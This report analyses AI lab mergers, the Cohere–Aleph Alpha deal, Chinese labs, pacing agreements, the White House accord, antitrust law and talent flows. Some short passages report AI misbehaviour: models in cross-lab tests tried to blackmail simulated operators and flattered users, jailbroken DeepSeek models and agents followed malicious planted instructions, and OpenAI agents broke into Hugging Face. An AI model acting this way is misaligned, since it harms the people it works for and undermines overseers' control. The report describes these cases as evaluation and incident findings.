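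The combined company will keep Cohere's name, have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and employ more than 1,000 people. Soltys (2026) reports in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha to take on AI* that Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive Ilhan Scheer will become chief operating officer and its co-founder Samuel Weinbach chief research officer. Aidan Gomez, a former Google Brain researcher, is Cohere's chief executive.

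In September the deal still needed regulators' approval, and the companies expected to complete it by the end of the year. In its October funding announcement, Cohere (2026) lists Aleph Alpha among the year's transactions but does not say whether regulators have approved the deal.

Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl, has an unusually large role as both an investor and a supplier. It owned more than 20 percent of Aleph Alpha and promised €500 million in "structured financing" for Cohere's next funding round. Its cloud service, STACKIT, will also host Cohere's systems. Alphabet similarly invests in and supplies Discovery Loop.

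Cohere completed the first part of that round in October and hopes to raise up to C$7 billion (about $5 billion). The Canadian government agreed to invest up to $1.14 billion, and Cohere plans to keep its headquarters in Canada and spend about $1.2 billion on computing there by 2030, according to *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic's stock-market listing raised sixteen times Cohere's whole target.

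### Independence from American suppliers

Cohere and Aleph Alpha sell what they call sovereign AI, meaning systems whose owners control the data, the computers and the model. A hospital or ministry can run Cohere's models on its own machines, even without an internet connection, so an American supplier could not cut it off the way OpenAI cut off Cursor.

Canada and Germany had been working towards this for months. Their ministers launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha shortly after the German startup ousted its* reports that Germany now plans to be an early large customer and to favour sovereign AI in public purchasing.

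This independence is only partial. Nvidia is one of Cohere's investors, and a country that buys Cohere's models may still run them on American chips. Germany also depends on American companies for much more than AI. In *Cohere übernimmt KI-Konkurrenten*, Henrich cites a report that the federal government has software contracts worth more than €8.35 billion with US firms, and doubts that the deal will threaten American dominance.

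### Aleph Alpha's retreat from the model race

Aleph Alpha released its own model, Luminous, in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT. In late 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding, but investors paid only €110 million of that for shares. Another €300 million was a ten-year research grant from a foundation set up by the owner of Schwarz Group, and the rest was revenue that investors had guaranteed.

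Aleph Alpha was much smaller than its reputation suggested. Bergen (2024), in *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement outside*, reports that it had forecast sales of €5.9 million for 2023 but made less than €1 million. In 2024 it stopped trying to outperform OpenAI's and Meta's models and turned to software that helps clients use AI from any supplier. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that "just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model".

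Andrulis blamed the cost of competing with a few rich companies. People close to Aleph Alpha also blamed slow decisions and the pressure of being a national champion. The company had turned down financing from Intel and concentrated on German customers, who provided at least 90 percent of its business. Mistral, a French start-up, faced the same American rivals in those months and kept releasing models, so high costs do not fully explain Aleph Alpha's troubles. Andrulis lost his job as chief executive in 2025 as Schwarz gained influence over the company.

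### Does the deal remove a competitor?

The deal between Cohere and Aleph Alpha does not change competition at the frontier. Aleph Alpha had chosen to leave that race a year and a half before the announcement, and Cohere is not one of the three or four leading labs. Under the race models, the deal should have almost no effect on how fast OpenAI or Anthropic moves.

The answer could be different in a narrower market. German authorities that want a sovereign supplier have few to choose from, and Soltys names Cohere and Mistral as the only leading labs outside the United States and China. The state of Baden-Württemberg was using models from both Aleph Alpha and Mistral in 2024. If Cohere would otherwise have bid against Aleph Alpha for such contracts, the merger removes a bidder and could leave the German government, which is encouraging the deal, with less bargaining power as a customer.

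The merged company's viability depends on how much quality customers will give up for control. Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, try to formalise this trade-off by scoring each model on capability, trust, affordability and compliance with local rules, then weighting the scores by customer. Their illustrative European bank gives trust and compliance 65 percent of the weight, so a weaker local model can easily get the highest score. But they chose those weights and have not yet tested them against what customers buy.

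Cohere's sales are better evidence. The company says its annual recurring revenue grew 165 percent in the year to September and that it now has 300 customers. That is a promising business, but not yet a rival to OpenAI. Mistral raised €3 billion the month the merger was agreed, so Europe has at least one other serious supplier.

### A weak safety framework

Cohere's safety framework is one of the least demanding that any lab has published. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 51 percent. The scores measure written commitments, which a lab may exceed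 or fail to meet in practice.

Cohere scored badly partly because it rejects the usual approach of setting thresholds for catastrophic abilities. It argues that research on dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons is immature, and concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today" (Cohere, 2025). This is defensible for a company that sells document search to banks.

This position becomes harder to defend as Cohere grows. The company now wants to train "frontier-level enterprise models", and its other deals this year expanded its work in life sciences and cybersecurity, two fields where other labs do set thresholds.

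Cohere also tests models for release against earlier versions. A model may launch if it shows no significant decline, so a much more capable model could pass by refusing harmful requests just as often as its weaker predecessor. Thinking Machines has a similar problem when it compares its open models with existing ones.

Private installation also makes supervision harder, because Cohere cannot see what customers do with a model on their own servers and relies on them to watch for misuse. But Cohere knows who those customers are, unlike a developer whose model anyone can download.

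The merger could have been a chance to write a stronger safety policy. Aleph Alpha is not among the twelve developers with a safety policy in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, so it has no published framework of that kind to contribute. Under Cohere's 2025 framework, the chief scientist decides whether a model is safe to release. The company should say whether the chief scientist will keep that authority once Weinbach runs research.

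### China's many labs

China has kept many competing developers where Canada and Germany are combining two.

| Developer | Main models | Background |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Grew out of a hedge fund |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Start-up founded in 2023 |
| Alibaba | Qwen | E-commerce and cloud company |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu | GLM | University spin-off, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 |
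| MiniMax | MiniMax | Start-up, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Social media company behind TikTok |

Researchers move among these companies and also join them from American ones. Wu Yonghui left Google for ByteDance in 2025, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's models, went to the phone maker Xiaomi. In March 2026 Lin Junyang, the technical leader of Qwen, left Alibaba. So far these moves have mostly spread skills across more Chinese companies, whereas Google and Microsoft concentrated skills when they hired the founders of small American labs.

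Many Chinese developers release open models, which others can run on their own chips. This helps the developers gain users worldwide even though they cannot afford enough chips to serve everyone themselves. It also puts downward pressure on prices everywhere. DeepSeek's release of a cheap, strong reasoning model caused Nvidia to lose $589 billion in market value in January 2025. According to Fortune (2026), some foreign users worry that Chinese models favour the Chinese government's views on history, politics and even medicine. This worry helps Mistral and Cohere sell their own models.

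### The shortage of chips

In remarks leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model but that Huawei could supply only 16,000, or 8 percent. He expected the shortage to last at least three years, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

Huawei expected to make about 750,000 of these chips in the year for all of China's AI companies. By Liang's figure, that would be enough for three frontier projects if nobody else got any, but if a dozen companies shared the chips, each might have too few for even one project. A merger of Chinese labs, or a government decision to give most of the chips to a single lab, could therefore change the race more than many American mergers would.

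Chinese labs also get computing power from sources other than Huawei. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for its Kimi K3 model, either by smuggling them into China or by using them remotely in Thailand. If he is right, Chinese labs have more computing power than Huawei's output suggests, but they cannot count on keeping it.

Liang had reason to stress the shortage, because he was explaining to investors what held his company back. Still, the gap is large by other measures. Transformer calculates that OpenAI planned to use about eight times DeepSeek's entire effective computing power just to run its automated research "intern".

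### The lag, and what an American merger would change

In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Kimi K3 later led some officials in Washington to fear that China was catching up, although it was still behind. The widening gap on the Intelligence Index between the best model and the best open model suggests that China is instead falling further behind.

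Comparisons of released models probably understate the American lead. For example, while Anthropic was holding back its Mythos models, outsiders could not compare them with Chinese models.

A seven-month lead gives American labs some room for caution. OpenAI's eleven-day pause in September used about 5 percent of that lead, whereas a six-month pause would use nearly all of it. American labs could pause for longer without losing their lead if Chinese labs also agreed to slow down, which is why some proposals for pacing AI are international.

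In Gan's model, if three American labs were the only competitors, merging them all would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 6 percent. If there were also a Chinese lab equal to them, the same mergers would leave two competitors, and the probability would fall only from 81 percent to 53 percent. No Chinese lab is an equal today, so the real effect should lie between these two results. The argument for consolidating American labs therefore gets weaker as Chinese labs catch up.

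### The dispute over copying

American labs and officials say that Chinese companies catch up partly by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This can save a developer much of the cost of finding out what good answers look like.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That July, Kratsios and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called distillation "stealing", and the administration was reportedly considering sanctions on companies that do it.

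DeepSeek denied the charge for R1, its best-known model. In a September 2025 paper in Nature, its researchers wrote that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning, though the web pages used to train the underlying model may have contained text generated by OpenAI's models. The denial does not cover the later accusation about Claude.

American labs also copy other labs' models. xAI distilled OpenAI's models, and Thinking Machines took some of Inkling's training data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot had released that model for others to use, whereas Anthropic forbids such use of Claude.

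Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation and how much from the company's own research. If distillation contributed a lot, an American pause would also slow Chinese labs, because they would have no newer models to copy. Sanctions against distillation would achieve little if it contributed only a small part.

### Are Chinese labs less careful?

Transformer says that Chinese companies have "much worse safety practices" than American ones but gives no evidence in the article. METR's list of safety policies provides some evidence. It includes developers from South Korea and the United Arab Emirates but none from China, although Zhipu had signed the Seoul pledge to publish such a policy.

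In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also twelve times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

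The difference is too large to dismiss just because the center is part of a government that wants American AI to win. A better objection is that the center ran downloaded copies, without the filters that DeepSeek uses in its own service. In its Nature paper, DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as an older OpenAI model's, and considerably better with those filters. Both results can be true, but for an open model the version without filters matters more.

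Chinese companies face some rules that American ones do not. They must pass a government security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, though the assessment focuses on political and other forbidden content. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that cover testing and dedicated safety staff. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for severe risks, including biological weapons and loss of control, and the laboratory tested Chinese and American models against it. This work shows that Chinese researchers take such dangers seriously, but the framework does not bind DeepSeek or Moonshot.

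Nationality may also be the wrong basis for comparing labs' safety. In the Future of Life Institute's safety index of December 2025, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai received grades in the D range, but so did Meta and xAI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did clearly better. But labs with better policies also tend to have more dangerous models, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI's.

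## Cooperation between labs that stay separate

In the race models, merging labs reduces risk mainly because the merged labs no longer try to beat each other. Separate labs could also agree to stop racing, and they would keep the variety and the checks on power that a merger removes. Since 2018, labs' attempts to cooperate have ranged from private warnings about attacks to a public call for the whole industry to slow down. The agreements that would restrain labs most are also the hardest to reconcile with competition law.

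### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI made the most radical promise of this kind in its 2018 Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It was worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

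OpenAI has promised to assist a rival that is careful enough and close enough to AGI, but OpenAI itself decides whether a rival qualifies. A company that believes it is the most careful would never have to help anyone. The promise was still on OpenAI's website in late 2025, when *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quoted it. OpenAI has not announced that any rival meets the condition, although Anthropic regularly has the best model and Hassabis thinks AGI is close. OpenAI probably came closest to assisting a rival one weekend in November 2023, when its board discussed a merger with Anthropic, but most of its staff wanted Altman back instead.

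### Sharing warnings and testing each other's models

The labs have had more success with modest forms of cooperation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum runs a fund for independent safety research. In March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members voluntarily tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new abilities in their models.

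Sharing warnings could prevent a lot of harm with little effort, because a trick that defeats one lab's safeguards often works on another's. But Felstead found very few public details about how the sharing works. Outsiders don't know how many warnings the members have exchanged or whether any of them changed a model because of one.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some of the usual external safeguards relaxed so that they would not interfere with the tests. Both labs published their results that August.

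OpenAI's tests found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's rules over a user's conflicting requests, but worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to get around their safety training. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

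Anthropic tested OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in simulated situations designed to bring out bad behaviour. It found o3 at least as well behaved as its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with misuse, including planning attacks. Most of the models from both companies flattered users too readily, and all the models sometimes tried to blackmail their simulated operators.

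Each lab published findings that embarrassed its own models as well as its rival's, so the exercise was more than a publicity stunt. Both labs also gave up fairly little, because the models were already on sale and the tests revealed little about how to build them. Neither lab got to examine the other's models before release, when a warning could still have changed the release. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude that August, it said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

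### The calls to slow down

In a June 2026 essay about AI systems that design their own successors, Anthropic wrote that it expected it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if other labs near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, lists Anthropic's conditions. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms and check that the others had stopped. They would also have to settle in advance what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

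The statement committed Anthropic to much less than the promise to pause it had dropped in February, since nobody can yet reliably verify a pause. But asking labs to stop without verification had already failed. Tens of thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models, but no lab paused.

In July, employees of several labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,386 signatories by mid-September, according to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026). The signatories, some of them senior, described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support an international effort. That paper gives the aim as developing the tools needed to pace AI, while *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal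 agreement* (Huamani, 2026) gives it as slowing automated AI development. These are different requests, because a government could pay for verification tools without anyone slowing down.

The July signatories addressed their request to the government and, unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, did not threaten to resign, so they put less pressure on the companies.

On September 12, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", with a three-step plan. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, the first step is to place independent evaluators inside the labs, with access like that of employees. Amodei thought regulation would be the most effective way to set the pace, because it would also cover companies that refused to cooperate. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day.

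### The White House accord

President Trump hosted the companies at the White House on September 29 and published a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

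The companies promised four layers of control but set no dates. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met them on December 3 and agreed on some dates with them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

| Layer | What each company promises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems unexpectedly | Announce a plan by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards by January 31, 2027 |
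| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Form it by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the controls and receive the auditor's reports | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The accord has no penalties, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline. The companies choose their own auditors and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, have not agreed on a single testing method. They have said they will meet regularly to develop standards.

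In its first ten weeks, the accord mostly produced a timetable. Some signatories had little left to do. OpenAI already had a board-level safety committee and had signed agreements with four outside assessors. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has more to do, but an independent committee there would have limited power because Musk has enough votes to replace the whole board.

Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. A firm that earns $200 million a year from a client has a reason not to upset it. Financial auditors have the same problem, but they work under laws that set out what they must check and punish them for missing fraud.

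Some of those rules may be coming. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that California has created a process for validating AI auditors and that Illinois requires safety audits. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which has many of the same elements as the accord.

### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, meaning that they accept no justification for them. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output usually fall into this category.

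A joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, because competitors promise to stop developing and releasing products. A safety standard is easier to defend, because labs can agree on how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons and still train and release models as fast as they like. But if the standard bars any model that fails, and nobody knows how to build one that passes, the standard has the same effect as a pause.

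Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for pausing work on dangerous models. If a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it and other labs stop work on similar models until the danger is under control. The legal risk depends on how the labs commit to pausing.

| Arrangement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
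| Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Higher, because one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work |
| The labs promise each other to pause | Highest, because a court might treat it as illegal *per se* |
| A law requires labs to stop at a set level of danger | Mostly removed, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement.

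Safety may not be an adequate defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the law assumes that competition is good for buyers. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI labs, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought their products. But a lab's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

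The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a qualifying venture, and companies that notify the government in time pay only actual damages if they lose. This protection suits a joint project on testing methods but is a poor fit for a pause, because the Act generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict the members' other research. The Act also protects organisations that write standards through open and balanced procedures, but not the companies that take part. Private meetings of the accord's six signatories would probably not qualify.

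### The lawsuit and the proposed exemption

Amodei anticipated this problem in his essay and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, which made the subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

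*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the executives' public statements, including Altman's remark that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

The plaintiffs will have to show that the executives made an agreement, not just that they shared an opinion. They also have little evidence of a slowdown. OpenAI's September pause followed an incident at the company, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all released stronger models that autumn. Release dates are weak evidence of what the labs do internally, so the companies' own records would better show whether there was an agreement or a slowdown.

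Lawyers disagree about whether the labs need a waiver. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. Felstead is more worried, but mainly about a binding pause, so the two views are compatible. Labs can probably share warnings and test results today, but they would be taking a serious legal risk if they promised each other to stop training.

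Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC explain in new guidelines when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. In 2024 the agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they have asked for public comments on the subject. New guidelines would help, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. Only Congress could remove most of the risk, by requiring labs to stop at specified levels of danger.

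### Does cooperation protect the largest labs?

Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He explains in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that regulation can keep new competitors out while the exemption lets existing companies cooperate. He was giving a personal opinion, but he is a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord. Cohere's Aidan Gomez objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

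The opposition grew in October. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article describes the exemption the companies wanted as broad, but Amodei had asked for a narrow one. The scope matters because an exemption for conversations about dangerous abilities would give the labs little commercial advantage, while one that covered the pace of development could let them delay expensive new models together and keep selling the old ones.

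The critics' case is strongest against rules that every developer must follow. Most start-ups could not afford a $1 billion evaluation contract, though Anthropic can. If the largest labs also write the standards, they can choose tests that suit their own models and are hard for open models to pass.

The argument is weaker against a pause that binds only the leading labs, because Cohere, Mistral and Thinking Machines could keep working and narrow the gap. A pause would protect the leaders only if it also covered the companies behind them, or if the leaders used the computing power freed from research to win customers.

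The American Conservative also questions METR's independence, because of funding and family ties between people connected with METR's donors and Anthropic's leaders. METR's published reviews give little support to this suspicion, since they criticised Anthropic's evidence and monitoring.

### How much risk each arrangement removes

Gan calculates the effects of several kinds of cooperation in the model with three equal labs. The effect of going from three labs to two is a useful comparison.

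| Arrangement | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Three labs race | 75% |
| One lab slows to the pace of a common rule and the others respond as they like | 57% |
| All three spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety instead of 5, with no limit on speed | 54% |
| Two labs race instead of three | 53% |
| A common rule on research that may delay AI by at most 12 months | 47% |
| A common rule without that limit | 6% |

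One careful lab achieves 27 percent of the reduction in danger that a rule binding all three would bring. Its rivals slow down a little, cutting research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, but they still produce most of the danger. This supports Anthropic's view that one lab pausing by itself would not accomplish much. It doesn't support the stronger claim that one lab's restraint makes everyone less safe, at least when the labs start out equal and pose the same danger.

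In this model, a voluntary pledge by all three labs to keep the slow pace would not last. Each lab would gain by speeding up again, because it would value a better chance at the prize far more than the extra safety from another month of delay.

Gan finds that the accord does not slow the race either. This follows almost directly from its terms, which don't limit speed. Audits could still reduce risk by making labs do more safety research, but even five times as much at every lab reduces risk only about as much as removing one competitor. The labs respond to the extra safety by racing harder, raising the share of their computing power spent on research from 50 to 75 percent.

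That response is probably exaggerated. The labs in Gan's model put 25 percent of their computing power into safety and 75 percent into research, which leaves none for customers. They lose nothing by doing so because the model leaves out revenue from current services. A real company would stop well short of that. The model also cannot measure whether an auditor would catch a dangerous fault, such as the network gap that OpenAI found in September. Catching such faults may be the accord's most useful contribution.

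### Restraint when labs can watch each other

The labs in Gan's model choose a pace once and keep to it. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time and respond to each other. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and the firms' top speed of 1. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would end all their profits.

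A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and falls at a rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise in a single number called the effective hazard:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain restraint, because racing pays better than pacing even though it is risky.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and restraint are both stable. Each firm does best by racing if it expects its rival to race, and by holding back if it expects its rival to hold back.
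- Above (1 − *g*)α, restraint is stable, but a firm would no longer want to race all the time even against a rival that did.

If α is 2, β is 1 and safety knowledge advances at half of top speed, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety knowledge advances at nine tenths of top speed, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms can then sustain restraint at much lower levels of danger, because they give up little growth by keeping pace with safety knowledge. Better safety research therefore encourages caution in this model, whereas in Gan's it encourages labs to go faster.

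In the middle range, what each lab does depends on what it expects the others to do. Public statements like those of September 12 could then slow the race without a binding contract, because they give each lab a reason to expect restraint from the others. But a competition lawyer could describe the same statements as rivals signalling an agreement.

Restraint also depends on how soon each firm can see the other's progress. A lab may have a new model for months before its rivals learn what it can do. If two firms agree to advance at a fraction *g* of top speed and one secretly races for *L* months, it builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) months before the other can react. Anthropic kept its first Mythos-class models from the general public for about four months. With a delay that long and *g* at 0.5, a cheating lab would gain the equivalent of two months' work at top speed.

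Fudenberg and Koh show that, for part of the middle range, restraint can last only if cheating is detected within a certain time. If detection takes longer, a lab gains more from its secret lead than it loses when cooperation ends. Evaluators inside the labs could speed up detection as well as find faults, but only if rivals learn what they find. The accord's auditors report to each company's own board, and the companies don't have to publish the results.

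Detailed reports to competitors would create another legal problem, because Felstead lists the exchange of commercially sensitive information among the antitrust risks. An evaluator could perhaps avoid this by telling the other labs only whether a company had stayed within an agreed limit. The limit would still need a legal basis, and every important lab, including those in China, would need an evaluator.

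Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing rivals' capabilities usually makes a race more dangerous, which seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh. In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so a team that learns a rival is close behind can only respond by taking less care. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also punish cheating by racing, and the threat of this deters cheating. The threat works only if the other lab discovers the cheating while it can still catch up. If AI research speeds up enough for a few weeks' lead to be decisive, even a monthly report from an evaluator could come too late.

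## What can be measured across labs: staff movement, openness and safety

The history of one lab cannot show whether a merger changed it or whether every lab was changing in the same way at the time. Answering that requires figures collected in the same way for many labs. Such figures exist for staff movement, openness and safety, but most are recent, and none were designed to study mergers or splits.

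### How long researchers stay

The best-known retention figures come from the *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) by SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks the careers of more than 650 million people. The firm looked at people whom each company had hired at least two years earlier and calculated the share still there at the end of their second year (Dataconomy, *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs*, 2025). That share was 80 percent at Anthropic, 78 at Google DeepMind, 67 at OpenAI and 64 at Meta.

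SignalFire published these rates in May 2025, so the people they cover had joined by May 2023, when Anthropic was about two years old. The rates are too early to reflect Meta's hiring spree or most of the new labs. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, was still using them in 2026.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor (Fortune, 2025). These ratios don't show how many people moved. OpenAI isn't among the six employers from which Anthropic hires most, according to The Pragmatic Engineer, whose list starts with Google and Meta and ends with the data company Databricks.

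The same lists also reflect past deals. Windsurf is one of DeepMind's main sources of recruits, a year after Google hired Windsurf's leaders. DeepMind's largest source is transfers from elsewhere in Google, so it can grow a lot without hiring from competitors.

The data firm Zeki has more recent figures comparing hires with departures among research and advanced engineering staff. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio of hires to departures was 22 to 1 at Anthropic, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 3 to 1 at Meta.

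Slower hiring could explain all of the fall in DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures. A lab that loses 100 people has a ratio of 12 to 1 if it hires 1,200 and 2 to 1 if it hires 200. The starting date also complicates the comparison, because Google merged Brain into DeepMind in April 2023. If Zeki counted Brain's researchers as arrivals, the merger produced part of the high starting ratio.

Counting staff moves reported in the press is less reliable. Keenable ran its automated search twice for the period from January 2025 to August 2026. *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026) lists 41 moves between frontier labs, 24 of them to Meta, while *Meta absorbed the largest frontier-lab talent flow since 2025* (2026) lists 20, 12 of them to Meta. Meta's share is about 60 percent in both, but journalists followed Meta's huge pay offers closely and ignored most ordinary job changes. Of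 the three labs with a 2025 figure from Zeki, Meta had the lowest ratio.

### Why departures can increase concentration

A lab can lose many people while talent becomes more concentrated, because concentration depends on where they go and whom the lab hires to replace them. Suppose four labs employ all 1,000 frontier researchers. The HHI in this table uses shares of researchers rather than sales.

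| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Lab D | New lab | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 100 people leave A and found a lab | 300 | 300 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 2,400 |
| 100 people leave A for B, and A hires 150 from C and 50 from D | 500 | 400 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 4,150 |

Lab A loses a quarter of its original staff in both cases, so a newspaper could report the departures in the same way. In the last row, two labs end up with 90 percent of the researchers, and Lab A hires two people for every one who leaves, about the same ratio as DeepMind's in the summer of 2026.

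Retention rates and hiring ratios can't show whether talent is becoming more concentrated. Measuring that would require an agreed definition of "frontier researcher" and a count of them at every lab, including the small ones.

### Academics and policy experts

Labs have also been hiring people who used to study them from outside. In June 2026, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* listed the economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas, who had left universities for the Anthropic Institute or Google DeepMind. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Henry Shevlin had gone to DeepMind, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had joined OpenAI. Korinek had co-written *Concentrating Intelligence* the year before.

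The median US professor of economics, philosophy or political science earns between $80,000 and $124,000, depending on the field. According to Transformer, an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Labs also offer staff information that outsiders can't get.

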